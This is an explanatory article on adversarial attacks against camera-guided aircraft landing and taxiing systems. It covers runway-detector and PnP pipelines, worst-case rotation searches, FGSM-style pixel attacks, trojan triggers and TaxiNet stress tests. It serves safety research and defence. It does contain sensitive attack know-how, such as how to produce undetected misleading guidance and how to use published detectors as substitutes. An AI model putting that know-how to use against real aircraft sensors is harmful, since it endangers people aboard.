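# Adversarial Attacks on Aircraft Sensors and the Risk to Vision-Based Landing

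## How a camera-guided landing works and how its inputs can be attacked

Vision-based landing uses camera images to guide an aircraft to a runway. A neural network usually locates the runway in each image, and a geometric calculation converts its place in the image into a position for the aircraft. Pilots do something similar by eye, and airliners have landed automatically using radio signals since the 1960s, so the new element is software that interprets the view outside. A small, well-chosen change to an image is known to be able to cause a large error in a neural network's output, and can therefore mislead an aircraft that steers by one. An attacker with the right transmitter can also deceive the aircraft's other sensors by imitating radio or laser signals.

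### Why aircraft makers want a camera

Most automatic landings depend on the instrument landing system (ILS), a pair of radio beams that ground antennas send up the approach path. The beam from beyond the far end of the runway gives left-right guidance, and the one from beside the touchdown point gives the descent angle. ILS works in fog, but every runway needs its own equipment, and *LARD* (Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues, 2025) cites high installation and maintenance costs and fewer landings per hour. Landings are lost because aircraft on the ground near the antennas reflect the signal, so in low visibility controllers keep a protected area clear and space arrivals further apart. In fog at London Heathrow in December 2006, these measures cut landings from about 60 an hour to about 30. Airlines therefore use automatic landing mainly in bad weather, and on a clear day the crew still has to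 see the runway to complete the landing. *LARD* also considers a future airliner with one pilot, who may be unable to handle alone every task in the last minutes before landing.

Global navigation satellite systems (GNSS), such as GPS, need far less equipment on the ground, but their signals are very weak by the time they reach an aircraft, so a jammer can drown them out. Jonathan Rigaud, who headed an Airbus automation project called Optimate, told FlightGlobal that GPS did not locate an aircraft with enough "robustness and integrity".

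*From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions* (2026) points out that a camera doesn't need ILS beams or, at least directly, navigation satellites. *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation* (2026) treats vision as a backup for when GPS or ILS is degraded or missing. Airbus (2026) also has a more commercial aim, which is automatic landing at airports that lack advanced ground equipment.

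### Which systems land aircraft in December 2026

The automatic landing systems in service steer by radio. On an airliner, two or three autopilots follow the ILS beams. A radio altimeter measures height above the ground and, at about 15 m, triggers the flare, the nose-up movement just before touchdown.

Garmin's Emergency Autoland, a newer system for light aircraft, takes over when a pilot can no longer fly. It is on more than 2,000 aircraft, according to AIN's *Emergency Autoland Reshaping General Aviation Market* (2026). Anyone aboard can activate it with a button, and it then picks an airport, flies a GPS approach, lands and brakes to a stop. Its first use in a real emergency came on 20 December 2025, when a King Air B200 lost cabin pressure after leaving Aspen, Colorado. The system engaged automatically, and the two pilots, who were conscious and on oxygen, let it land near Denver. According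 to the UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Garmin Emergency Autoland* (2024), the system uses GNSS and the radio altimeter for descent and flare, then GNSS to stay on the centreline. The regulator also warns that the aircraft will not break off the landing and climb away if something blocks the runway.

Cameras are certified for use in landing, but with a pilot interpreting the image. Since 2001, some business jets have carried infrared cameras that show the scene ahead on a transparent display, where the pilot looks for the runway lights and markings.

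Neural networks that do this job are still in research and flight test. Airbus has gone furthest with large aircraft. *Airbus Validates Computer Vision-Based Technologies to Increase Safety Through Automation*, from Acubed, reports that a 2020 project, ATTOL, landed an A350 using computer vision. By January 2023, a successor, DragonFly, was testing automatic landing on an A350-1000 (Airbus, 2023). A later project, Optimate, focused on movement around the airport, using a truck fitted with an A350 cockpit, LiDAR, radar, cameras and GPS. It ended in October 2026 after 500 hours on the tarmac, according to *Airbus UpNext Completes Optimate Automated Ground Operations Campaign* (Comoglio, 2026). The landing work uses several types of camera, satellite positioning and LiDAR, Airbus's autonomy lead Matthieu Gallas told Wormald in *Airbus's edge-AI vision could help pilots land jets without ground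 assistance*. In June 2026, Airbus still described its Vision Landing Application as "far from commercial certification".

Daedalean, a Swiss company, tested a camera-based landing system in Florida in March 2021 with US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) staff aboard. Future Transport News describes the system as a backup to other navigation. A company representative told Vertical that Daedalean later flew a helicopter around a 70-nautical-mile circuit without GNSS and finished with optical landing guidance. The company first sought regulatory approval for a different product, a camera system that detects other aircraft, which AIN (2025) expected to be approved by the end of 2025. Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, similarly named runway-overrun alerts and then traffic detection as the European regulator's likely first approvals. Both functions inform the crew,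 which is easier to certify than steering the aircraft.

Two autonomous flights in 2026 are not by themselves evidence of progress in vision-based landing, because aircraft can land themselves without a camera, as those with Garmin's system do. Walsh's *Merlin Completes Autonomous Landing At EAA AirVenture Oshkosh* (2026) describes a Cessna 208B that landed itself at a public air show on 17 July, but does not name the aircraft's sensors. AirPro News' *Joby Aviation Completes First Autonomous US Transcontinental Flight* (2026) describes a 3,199-mile trip on which the safety pilot never touched the controls.

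A camera records brightness and colour by direction, so it gives angles but no distances. LiDAR times reflected laser pulses to measure the distance to solid surfaces, typically within about a kilometre. Weather radar measures the strength of microwave echoes from rain. An inertial unit measures the aircraft's own acceleration and rotation; it needs no outside signal, but its position estimate drifts. A radio altimeter times a radio echo from the ground directly below. An ILS receiver measures how far the aircraft is off each beam, and a GNSS receiver computes position from the arrival times of satellite signals. An airliner normally carries all of these except LiDAR and a guidance camera. Air taxis vary by design, but GNSS and inertial units are standard, cameras or LiDAR are common on those meant to fly themselves, and weather radar is rare. A small drone usually has only GNSS, a cheap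 inertial unit and a camera, sometimes with a small LiDAR.

### From image to position

*LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual processing chain, which it takes from Daedalean. A detector network draws a box around the runway, and software crops the image to that box. A second network locates keypoints, usually the four corners of the runway. A conventional calculation, without machine learning, then uses these points to find the aircraft's pose, which consists of three numbers for position and three for orientation.

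Many detectors come from the YOLO family, a line of fast networks for locating objects in images. They output a list of candidate boxes, each with a confidence score between 0 and 1. *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation* describes a version in which one network supplies both boxes and keypoints, and the software keeps the highest-scoring candidate if its score clears a threshold. This rule matters for security because the chain produces nothing if the real runway's score falls below the threshold, and continues with the wrong object if something else scores higher than the runway.

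The system crops the image because the runway's size in it changes so much during an approach. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) explains that without the crop, a single network would have to learn to locate runways at any scale and to ignore large areas of sky and terrain. The system's second-stage network divides the cropped image into patches and computes a score for each patch and each keypoint. It then uses an operation called soft-argmax, which converts each keypoint's scores into weights that add up to one and takes the weighted average of the patch positions as the keypoint's coordinates. The result is precise when nearly all the weight is on one patch, but if the weight is split between two places, the result falls somewhere between them, where there may be no corner.

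The same paper describes a limit on the camera's independence. Where an airport has parallel runways, the image doesn't show which one the aircraft is meant to land on, so the network needs that information from another source. This is the normal case, since airports with two or more runways handle 80% of commercial traffic, according to Bougacha and colleagues.

The last step is Perspective-n-Point, or PnP. A database gives the real position of each corner, *Xᵢ*, and the network gives its position in the image, *uᵢ*. For any pose, a rotation *R* and a shift *t*, the camera's geometry predicts where each corner should appear. PnP searches for the pose that brings prediction and measurement closest together:

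minimise over *R* and *t*: Σᵢ ‖ *uᵢ* − π(*R Xᵢ* + *t*) ‖²

Here π is the camera's projection from three dimensions to the image. The gaps that remain at the best pose are the residuals. Four corners supply eight measurements for six unknowns, and only the two extra measurements make it possible to detect an error. Three corners leave no extra measurements, and several poses can fit the image exactly. Two corners are not enough to determine the pose. Losing corners is normal late in the approach, as the near ones slide out of the frame or behind an obstruction, and *Keyline Detection with YOLO* (2026) notes that pose solvers that use only keypoints can fail at that point. The paper's network also detects the runway's lines.

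The resulting position can go straight to the autopilot or, more plausibly, into a Kalman filter, a standard method for combining readings from several sensors that gives less weight to those with larger expected errors.

### Where the system is meant to work

A camera-guided landing system is meant to work only within its operational design domain, a set of conditions such as distance, angle and weather. The two LARD datasets, which supply much of the public training and test material for runway detection, illustrate such a domain. The first has 14,433 synthetic training images from 32 runways, each labeled with the pixel positions of the runway's four corners. LARD 2.0 has about 110,000 synthetic images from 260 of the world's busier airports, rendered with three virtual globes and two flight simulators.

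LARD 2.0 covers the approach from 6,000 m to 280 m before the runway threshold, with the aircraft within 3° of the centreline on either side, or about 314 m at the far end and 15 m at the near end. The vertical limits are 1.8° and 5.2°, which Bougacha and colleagues measure from a point 305 m beyond the threshold. An airliner at 140 knots crosses the whole segment in about 80 seconds. On a normal 3° descent, it leaves the segment roughly 30 m above the ground, before the flare, so the aircraft would still need another sensor for the touchdown even if the network worked perfectly within these limits.

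The domain also assumes clear weather and a runway with the standard threshold stripes. It is limited to clear weather partly because some of the image sources cannot render cloud or night. As a result, the results don't cover fog, where ILS is most useful and a visible-light camera is least useful.

### What one pixel is worth

A worked example shows how errors in the image become errors in position. A camera with a 25 mm lens and pixels 3.4 micrometres across has a focal length *f* of about 7,350 pixels, which is the lens's focal length divided by the pixel width. A runway of width *W* at distance *Z* spans *w* = *fW*/*Z* pixels. For a runway 50 m wide, that is about 368 pixels at 1 km and 123 at 3 km.

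Rearranging the formula gives the distance from the measured width: *Z* = *fW*/*w*. A one-pixel error in the width changes the distance by about *Z*²/(*fW*), so the error grows with the square of the distance. It is 3 m at 1 km, 24 m at 3 km and 98 m at 6 km, the limit of LARD 2.0. These errors are not alarming in themselves. On a 3° descent, the 24 m error at 3 km corresponds to a little over 1 m of height, and the aircraft still has most of a minute to take better measurements.

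Sideways errors matter more because they determine whether the wheels land on the runway. If an inertial unit supplies the heading, an attacker who wants to shift the computed position by 25 m, half the runway's width, has to move the runway in the image by about 184 pixels at 1 km or 61 pixels at 3 km. Moving the corners by a pixel or two therefore achieves little against this camera.

The position error caused by a given pixel error depends heavily on the camera's resolution. A typical LARD 2.0 image is 1,024 pixels wide and covers 60°, which gives a focal length of only 887 pixels. At 3 km, the runway is then 15 pixels wide, so a one-pixel error in its width changes the estimated range by about 200 m, and a 7-pixel shift corresponds to a sideways displacement of 25 m. A pixel error reported for a published attack is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the camera and the distance.

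### Kinds of attack

An adversarial perturbation is a change to a sensor's input that someone has chosen to make the system that reads it give a wrong answer. In symbols, let *x* be the image, *p* the true pose and *g* the whole chain from image to computed pose. Let *A* be the set of changes open to the attacker, and *d* a measure of error, such as metres off the centreline. The worst perturbation is the solution of

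maximise over *a* in *A*: *d*( *g*(*a*(*x*)), *p* )

Disagreements about whether an attack is realistic are mostly about what the set *A* should contain. It might contain every image in which each pixel's brightness is within ε of the original, where ε is too small a change to notice. It might instead contain images with any pattern inside one patch of ground and no changes elsewhere. *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation* uses geometric transformations of the whole image. A system that is safe against one of these sets can still be defenseless against another.

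An attacker can choose pixel errors that add up to the maximum position error, while random one-pixel errors at the four corners partly cancel. Random errors also tend to produce a shape that no real runway would make from any viewpoint, which shows up in the residuals. In the worst case, an attack moves all four corners to where they would appear from a different position, and PnP fits that false position perfectly.

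A digital attack edits the recorded data somewhere between the camera and the network. Researchers like it because it is easy to run and shows how bad the network's errors can get, but on a real aircraft it requires access to the avionics, and an intruder with that access may have simpler options. A physical attack changes the scene or the signal that reaches the sensor, using, for example, a printed pattern, projected light or a laser pulse. It needs no access to the aircraft, but the attacker must find a single change that works over a range of distances, angles and lighting, which is harder than altering one stored image. Spoofing, which means sending a sensor a false signal that it accepts as real, is a physical attack, and forged ILS beams are an example.

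Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the network's internals and can calculate how each pixel affects the output, then adjust the image towards the maximum effect. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only observe outputs, and must either use trial and error or develop the perturbation on a substitute network and hope it also works on the target. Ducoffe and colleagues note that neither Airbus nor Daedalean has disclosed its landing networks. Outsiders would therefore seem limited to black-box attacks, but they could use as substitutes the trained runway detectors that Bougacha and colleagues have published.

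### Two ways to fail

An attack's effect on a landing depends less on the size of the error than on whether the system detects it. In a loss of guidance, the system detects a failure because no box clears the threshold or the residuals are too large, and the crew or autopilot can break off the approach. With misleading guidance, the system reports a wrong position as valid, so nothing prompts anyone to intervene and the autopilot steers towards the wrong place.

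Designers of ILS autoland have worked with this distinction for decades. Their aircraft carry two or three sets of receivers and computers that compare results. A disagreement high on the approach triggers a warning and, if necessary, a go-around. Duplicate cameras would help much less against a pattern on the ground, because each camera would record it.

Loss of guidance is less severe than misleading guidance, but it can still be dangerous. A go-around uses fuel and time, and an attacker who can force one may be able to force the next. If an aircraft's only pilot is incapacitated, there may be nobody to take over. Raising the confidence threshold lets fewer wrong positions through but discards more good images. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) proposes rejecting faulty outputs in flight. This replaces misleading guidance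 with loss of guidance, which is an improvement only while the aircraft can still climb away or use another sensor.

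## Searching for the worst change to a runway image

In August 2026, Gregoire Theau and Mélanie Ducoffe of Airbus published *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation*, which searches for the changes to a runway image that cause the largest position errors. It tests a landing chain made up of a YOLOv8-Pose network and PnP. The search can rotate the whole image, as if the aircraft had rolled to one side, and in some tests it can also change the contrast, as cloud or glare might, but it cannot alter individual pixels.

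For each image, the search tries to solve

maximise over θ in Θ: *E*(θ) = ‖ *p̂*(θ) − *p* ‖

Here θ is the change (an angle, or an angle and a contrast factor), Θ is the range of changes the search may try, *p̂*(θ) is the position the chain computes from the changed image, and *p* is the true position. Rolling a camera does not move it, so a perfect chain would give the same position at every angle. An image "survives" if no change the search tries pushes the error above 1,000 m, and the survival rate is the percentage of images that survive. If the network misses the runway or finds fewer than four corners, PnP cannot run, so Theau and Ducoffe record an error of 5,000 m.

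### Why gradient search stalls

The standard way to attack a neural network is to follow the gradient. The attacker calculates how a slight change in the input affects the error, takes a small step in the direction that increases the error, and repeats. Theau and Ducoffe adapted APGD, a strong attack of this kind, to adjust the roll angle and contrast instead of the pixels. The calculation needs a derivative at every stage, which ordinary PnP solvers do not supply, so they used a differentiable solver called BPnP. On 1,000 unaltered images, the median error was 201 m with the ordinary solver and 238 m with BPnP, and they conclude that the change of solver does not explain the attack's poor results. That is probably right, but BPnP's mean error was 58.6%, which suggests that some errors were enormous, and this could matter because the attack searches for large errors.

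With rotation alone, the gradient attack did no better than trying angles at random. With contrast added, it did worse.

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, found the same weakness in attacks on image classifiers. They allowed rotations of up to 30° and shifts of up to about 10% of the image. A classifier that was right on 76% of unaltered photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection, was still right on 63% after a gradient attack of 200 steps. Taking the worst of ten random changes lowered its accuracy to 48%, and searching a grid of angles and shifts lowered it to 31%. When they plotted the classifier's error against angle and shift, they found many separate peaks, most of them low, and a gradient attack climbs the nearest one and stops there.

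This happens much less when the attacker can change pixels, because an image has hundreds of thousands of them and some combination nearly always increases the error further. With a single angle to adjust, the attacker can only increase or decrease it slightly. The landing chain probably makes the problem worse. Once the network loses the runway, the recorded error is 5,000 m whatever the angle, so the gradient there is zero. Just outside that region, the gradient gives no sign that a large jump is close.

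### How DIRECT divides the range

As an alternative, Theau and Ducoffe tested GeoRobust, a tool that Wang, Xu and colleagues built for image classifiers in *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-Scale Neural Networks* (2023). GeoRobust uses DIRECT (short for "dividing rectangles"), a 1993 algorithm that needs only the chain's outputs.

Suppose the error can change by at most *K* metres per degree of roll. If the error at the middle of an interval is *E*(*c*), and the interval extends *r* degrees to either side, no angle inside it can produce an error above *E*(*c*) + *Kr*. If *K* were known, the search could keep splitting the interval with the highest upper bound. In practice nobody knows *K*, so DIRECT splits every interval that would have the highest bound for at least one value of *K*. A small *K* favours intervals where the error is already high, and a large *K* favours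 wide intervals that the search has barely explored, so each round splits some of both kinds.

For a range of ±15°, the search first tests 0°, then −10° and +10°, which gives three 10° intervals. If +10° produces the largest error, the search splits the interval from 5° to 15° into thirds and tests 6.7° and 13.3°. In the next round, it splits the more promising of the two remaining wide intervals and perhaps the best of the narrow ones. With contrast as a second variable, the intervals become rectangles. GeoRobust also splits several rectangles of the same size at once, because a graphics processor can evaluate many images in parallel.

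If the error varies continuously, DIRECT eventually gets as close as desired to the worst case. Theau and Ducoffe extend this guarantee to the landing chain under several conditions, including that the network selects the same candidate runway throughout the range. A rotation that makes the network stop detecting the runway or select a different object breaks that condition, so the guarantee does not cover some of the most serious failures.

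They also report that within ten rounds the search narrows the area that could contain the worst case by more than 80%, and they describe the discarded area as mathematically safe. That seems too strong. Wang and colleagues' proof of convergence depends on DIRECT eventually splitting every rectangle, including those it passed over earlier, so a rectangle that is not due for splitting in round ten may still contain the worst case. The reduction does not prove safety, but it could help guide a slower method that does.

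With only one or two variables, a fine grid would also work, since steps of a tenth of a degree cover ±30° in 601 evaluations. The comparison shows that gradient attacks are a poor test for rotations, and that anyone who relied on them would overestimate the chain's safety. But the case for DIRECT over simpler searches would be stronger with more variables, such as pitch, yaw and blur.

### Results on 100 images

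Theau and Ducoffe ran the main tests on 100 images drawn at random from LARD 2.0, using a network trained on the same dataset. They set roll limits from ±2° up to ±30°, a bank angle airliners rarely exceed. They attribute roll of up to 5° to ordinary crosswind and light turbulence, and roll of 10° to 15° to heavy turbulence or a tight manoeuvre.

GeoRobust produced the lowest survival rate at every limit. Survival fell to nearly zero under the most extreme combination, which allowed ±30° of roll and contrast from 0.4 to 2.5 times the original. A more moderate test allowed ±10° of roll and contrast from 0.7 to 1.4 times the original, with a time limit for each image. The gradient attack's median error levelled off at around 500 m, while GeoRobust's passed 1,000 m within two seconds, which means that more than half of its images had failed.

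The roll needed to bring survival below 10% also depended on distance. It was roughly 15° for images taken less than about 2,600 m from the runway and about 30° for those taken farther out. The gradient attack mostly failed to bring survival that low even at 45°, the largest angle tested.

### What the failures mean

The difference between 15° and 30° may have more to do with the training images than with distance. Bougacha and colleagues limited roll in LARD 2.0 to ±10° within 2,500 m of the runway, ±15° from there to 4,500 m, and ±30° beyond. The search adds its rotation to whatever roll an image already has, so an extra 15° in the same direction takes every close image past the 10° limit, and an extra 30° takes practically every image farther out past its own limit. In both cases, the network fails almost completely only when the search can produce more roll than the dataset contains at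 that distance. Even in the moderate test, with ±10° of added roll, the search could push about two-thirds of the images past their limits.

If this explanation is correct, much of the weakness is a gap in the training data, which is easier to fix than a flaw in the method. Bougacha and colleagues provide some evidence that training on more extreme cases helps. They labelled a second group of runways, seen with the aircraft's position or attitude outside the normal limits but within twice those limits. A detector trained only on normal cases found 56% of these runways, and one trained on both groups found 95%. However, roll was only one of the variables, and finding a runway is easier than locating its corners accurately.

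Some failures may also come from how the experiment fills the empty corners of a rotated image. Theau and Ducoffe fill them with a mirror image of the scene, which avoids black borders but shows the network something no camera would record. Engstrom and colleagues found that classifiers trained with one kind of filling and tested with another lost significant accuracy.

The 1,000 m threshold is very loose for a landing. An error of 25 m to the side puts the aircraft at the edge of a 50 m runway, so an image could "survive" with an error many times larger than one that causes a crash. Even on unaltered images, the chain wasn't accurate enough for landing, with a median error of about 200 m. With the true corner positions, the median error was still about 70 m, which rounding the corners to whole pixels would be enough to explain. Much of the error comes from the low resolution of the images,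 and using only four corners adds to it. For an aircraft 1 km from the runway, *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation* (2026) calculates that the bound on undetected along-track error is more than 400 m with four keypoints and about 32 m with 20.

A small image error is also more likely to exceed a fixed threshold at long range. At 6 km, a one-pixel error in the runway's width changes the distance estimate by about 800 m, so a slight disturbance is enough to make the chain fail. At 1 km, a chain that judged distance by width alone would have to measure the runway at half its true width to fail. The close images nevertheless failed at smaller angles, which suggests that the network was failing to detect the runway or badly misplacing its corners.

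The survival rate does not distinguish a missed runway from a wrong position, although the difference matters a great deal for safety. A missed runway is a loss of guidance, while a position that is wrong by 1,000 m but clears the confidence threshold (0.25 in these tests) is misleading guidance. A missed runway is usually the safer failure, but scoring it as a 5,000 m error makes it look like the worse one.

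The experiment is weak evidence about attackers. GeoRobust needs only black-box access and the true position, but it works on stored images. Someone on the ground cannot make an airliner roll by 15°, and an intruder able to rotate images inside the avionics would have little reason to limit the attack to rotation. Theau and Ducoffe present the search time as a measure of how plausible the threat is, but at 140 knots an aircraft travels about 144 m in two seconds, so the camera's view would have changed before the search finished.

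The results are more useful as a test of bad weather, because turbulence occurs without an attacker. Even then, the aircraft has defences that the experiment leaves out. Its inertial unit measures roll, so software could level the image before passing it to the network. The position may also go through a Kalman filter, as in *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions*, which can reject a position that suddenly jumps by a kilometre. The filter would have more trouble if a bank lasted several seconds and the errors in successive images were consistent. Theau and Ducoffe suggest studying sequences of images in future work.

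### Pixel-level attacks on runway detectors

An attacker who can edit the image itself has far more freedom. The simplest pixel-level attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes a single step:

*x*′ = *x* + ε · sign( ∇ₓ *L*( *f*(*x*), *y* ) )

Here *x* is the image, *f* the network, *y* the correct answer and *L* a measure of how wrong the network is. The gradient ∇ₓ*L* shows whether brightening or darkening each pixel would increase the error, and at what rate. The sign function keeps only the direction, so every pixel becomes brighter or darker by the same small amount ε. A colour image 1,024 pixels square contains about 3.1 million brightness values. Each change has a tiny effect, but they all push the output in the same direction and together can outweigh the real signal. Stronger versions of the attack take many smaller steps and recalculate the gradient each time.

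In *Federated Adversarial Learning for Robust Autonomous Landing Runway Detection*, Li, Angelov and colleagues (2024) applied FGSM and six other pixel-level attacks to images from the first LARD dataset. All seven were digital attacks on stored images, and the methods normally require white-box access. The network they attacked was a large vision transformer, first trained on pictures of road lanes, that estimated six quantities, including the distance to the runway, the approach angles and the aircraft's roll. They applied every attack to each of the test set's 2,221 synthetic images and 103 frames from real landings.

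Their defence is a form of adversarial training, which trains the network on attacked images paired with the correct answers. They combined it with federated learning, in which several organisations train a shared model without exchanging their images. The table gives the average error over the six quantities.

| Version of the network | Synthetic images | Real images |
|---|---|---|
| No defence, under attack | 52.5% | 59.1% |
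| Adversarial training alone, under attack | 31.6% | 38.3% |
| Full method, under attack | 21.4% | 29.0% |
| Full method, no attack | 19.5% | 26.3% |

With the full method, the attacks add only about two or three percentage points to the error, so the defence works against them. Adversarial training accounts for only part of the gain. Federated learning alone reduced the error on attacked synthetic images from 52.5% to 44.2%, which Li and colleagues attribute to the variety of the participants' data.

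The remaining error is still large. If the 19.5% applied equally to distance, the aircraft would misjudge 3 km by almost 600 m even without an attacker. The experiment also gives the system no way to reject a bad answer, so it measures how large the errors are but not how many of them a working aircraft would catch.

### Why adversarial training may not carry over

Li and colleagues used the same attack algorithms for training and testing, so their results show resistance only to attacks the network was trained on. A real attacker could use others.

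*Defense That Attacks* (2025) calls adversarial training the most reliable defence available, but experiments on image classifiers suggest that its benefits are narrow. *Model-Free Adversarial Purification via Coarse-To-Fine Tensor Network Representation* (2025) finds that adversarially trained models resist the attacks they were trained on but do poorly against others. Researchers can train a model on several kinds of attack at once, but *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) points out that this assumes they know all of them in advance.

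Adversarial training on pixel changes gives little protection against rotation. Wang and colleagues compared two versions of a classifier under their worst combination of rotation, shift and scaling. The ordinary version was right on 28.2% of images and the adversarially trained one on 30.6%. On handwritten digits, Engstrom and colleagues found that pixel-level training reduced accuracy under the worst rotation and shift from 26% to about 1%. Both studies tested classifiers, which choose a label, and a network that locates corners might behave differently. But there is no obvious reason to expect a runway detector hardened against FGSM to cope better with a steep bank or a pattern painted on the ground.

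Training on rotations works better. Engstrom and colleagues tried ten random rotations and shifts of each training image and trained the network on the one it handled worst. On ImageNet, this raised accuracy under the worst change from 31% to 53%, while adding random rotations without picking the worst raised it only to 33%. The same approach would be a natural next step for the landing network that Theau and Ducoffe tested, but the retrained network would still need testing on changes left out of its training. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) tests image classifiers this way, with 23 kinds of perturbation.

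Hardening a network can also help an attacker fool a different one. *Defense That Attacks* trained 36 image models adversarially and found that perturbations developed on them fooled other models more often than perturbations developed on ordinary models did. Nobody seems to have tested this with runway detectors. If the result holds there, publishing a hardened detector would give outsiders a better substitute on which to develop attacks against the secret networks on real aircraft.

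### No published attack on the runway scene

As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have used a printed, painted or projected pattern in the scene to mislead a runway detector or a landing system's position estimate. The closest work has a different target or requires different access.

*An Experimental Study of Trojan Vulnerabilities in UAV Autonomous Landing* (2025) attacks a drone's landing network by planting a hidden trigger in its training data. The network behaves normally until the trigger appears. *6DAttack* (2025) plants similar triggers in networks that estimate the pose of objects, including one that uses keypoints and PnP, as a landing chain does. *Adversarial samples for deep monocular 6D object pose estimation* (2022) attacks object-pose networks by altering their input images, without access to their training. Neither object-pose paper involves a runway.

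Physical patterns have worked against other airborne cameras. *On the adversarial robustness of aerial detection* (Chen and Chu, 2024) reviews experiments in which patterns on the ground lowered a detector's scores for vehicles by 25% to 85%. *Flying Adversarial Patches* (2023) uses patterns to manipulate a small drone's flight.

Attacking a runway detector in this way would probably be harder. On a 3° approach, the camera sees the ground at such a shallow angle that a flat pattern appears only about a nineteenth as long as it is. The pattern would also have to keep working as the aircraft closes from 6,000 m to 280 m and the runway grows more than twentyfold in the image. To mislead the guidance and not just hide the runway, it would have to shift all four detected corners consistently from one image to the next.

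These difficulties suggest that attacks would succeed less often than they do against parked vehicles, but confirming this would take a test. The lack of published attacks may only mean that few people have tried, since a full-scale experiment would need a runway and an aircraft.

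## Repeated small errors in a camera-steered taxiing system

The searches described so far look for a large error in a single stored image. An aircraft that steers by camera works in a closed loop, where each image affects the steering, which affects the next image. The loop may correct an error within seconds or let it build up, so the error in one image does not show how far the aircraft will stray.

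The best-studied example is TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system that keeps a taxiing aircraft on the centreline. A camera on the right wing films the ground ahead. From each image, a neural network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline and the angle between its heading and the centreline, and a simple controller converts both into a steering command. Boeing's network has 24 layers and takes colour images of 360 by 200 pixels. Researchers at Stanford trained a much smaller version that takes grey images of 8 by 16 pixels. Nearly all the published experiments used the flight simulator X-Plane.

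### One wrong image and many

Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, give the steering rule for the small version:

φ = −0.74 *p̂* − 0.44 *θ̂*

Here φ is the steering angle in degrees, *p̂* is the estimated distance from the centreline in metres, and *θ̂* is the estimated heading error in degrees. The aircraft moves at 5 m/s and updates its steering once a second.

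If the aircraft is on the centreline and one image gives a position that is wrong by 10 m, the controller steers by 7.4° for one second, which turns the aircraft by about 7°. If the following images are correct, the aircraft drifts a little over 1 m to the side and then comes back. If every image contains the same 10 m error, the controller keeps steering until the estimated distance is zero, and by then the aircraft is 10 m off the centreline, at the edge of the runway. A constant heading error of 5° also shifts the path, by about 3 m.

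A constant error therefore produces a limited displacement. To push the aircraft further, an attacker has to vary the error over time or find places where the network is easier to fool.

### Searching for the worst sequence

*Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer, 2020) searched for such sequences with adaptive stress testing, which uses reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to find the most likely series of disturbances that makes a system fail. The test aircraft was a simulated Cessna 208B that taxied at 5 m/s and took one image per second. A neural network with only 32 nonlinear units steered it using 8-by-16-pixel images.

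The system worked well when nobody disturbed it. In 400 runs that started up to 5 m from the centreline and with a heading up to 20° off, the aircraft was never much more than 1 m from the centreline after 20 seconds.

Julian and colleagues used Marabou, a tool for verifying neural networks, to find the change to each image that would push the steering furthest left or right without altering any pixel by more than a set limit. This left only a direction, and in some runs a strength, to search over at each step. Searching over all 128 pixels in dozens of successive images would have taken far too long. A run counted as a failure if the aircraft went more than 10 m off the centreline.

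| Largest change to any pixel (black = 0, white = 1) | Result of the search with two choices per step |
|---|---|
| 0.020 | No failure; aircraft stayed within 5 m |
| 0.027 | No failure found |
| 0.028 | Failure after 26 steps |
| 0.035 | Failure after 21 steps |
| 0.040 | Failure after 11 steps |

A change of 0.028 is about 7 grey levels out of 255. With a change of 0.040, pushing the aircraft left in every image was enough to make it leave the taxiway. This failed at 0.035, where the successful sequence steered the aircraft right before turning it sharply left. When the search could also choose weaker changes, it found longer sequences in which the aircraft swung back and forth across the centreline until it left the taxiway.

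Random changes had much less effect. Julian and colleagues tried 5,000 random changes to each image, with the same limit of 0.035, and used the one that affected the steering most. The aircraft still stayed within 5 m. A system can therefore pass a test with random noise and fail against chosen changes of the same size.

The failures also depended on where the aircraft crossed the centreline, because the network was easier to fool in the gaps between the painted dashes. When the researchers replayed a successful sequence from other starting points, the aircraft left the taxiway only if it crossed in a gap. An attacker with a fixed sequence would therefore need to time it well, but a second version of the search learned a policy that adapted to the aircraft's position.

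This is a white-box digital attack that edits every image inside the system, so it has no physical range. The simulated system has no check that could reject a bad estimate, so it fails by giving misleading guidance. The search treats the disturbance in each image as independent of the one before. That is reasonable for sensor noise, but a puddle or shadow affects many images in a row, so the search's likelihood scores are weak evidence of how often such failures would happen on a real taxiway.

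The 0.028 figure is not a safety limit either, because a search that finds no failure does not prove that none exists. Rober, Rose and How (2026), in *GUARDIAN*, drove a similar simulated aircraft off the runway with changes of at most 0.021. Their simulation updates the steering ten times a second and adds small disturbances to the aircraft's motion, which may explain the difference.

### Shadows, junctions and painted lines

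The same kind of failure can happen without an attacker. Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, tested a version of TaxiNet that Boeing supplied. They used VerifAI, a toolkit that varies simulation conditions to find failures. Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 m of the centreline. The tests started up to 8 m away and at angles of up to 30°, so the researchers gave the aircraft ten seconds to get within 1.5 m and required it to stay there for the rest of the 30-second run.

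It met this requirement in only 55.2% of about 4,000 runs, and in 9.1% it left the runway. Some of the starting positions were difficult, so these are not failure rates for normal taxiing. But the network's position estimates were responsible for all the failures. When the researchers gave the controller the true position instead, the aircraft met the requirement in every case that had failed.

The taxiing system performed poorly in the dim light of early morning and at a junction where another runway interrupted the markings. It was erratic on clear afternoons, and Fremont and colleagues suspected the aircraft's own shadow, which moved across the image as the day went on. When they switched off shadows in the simulator, the fluctuations disappeared. A tyre mark on the runway had almost no effect.

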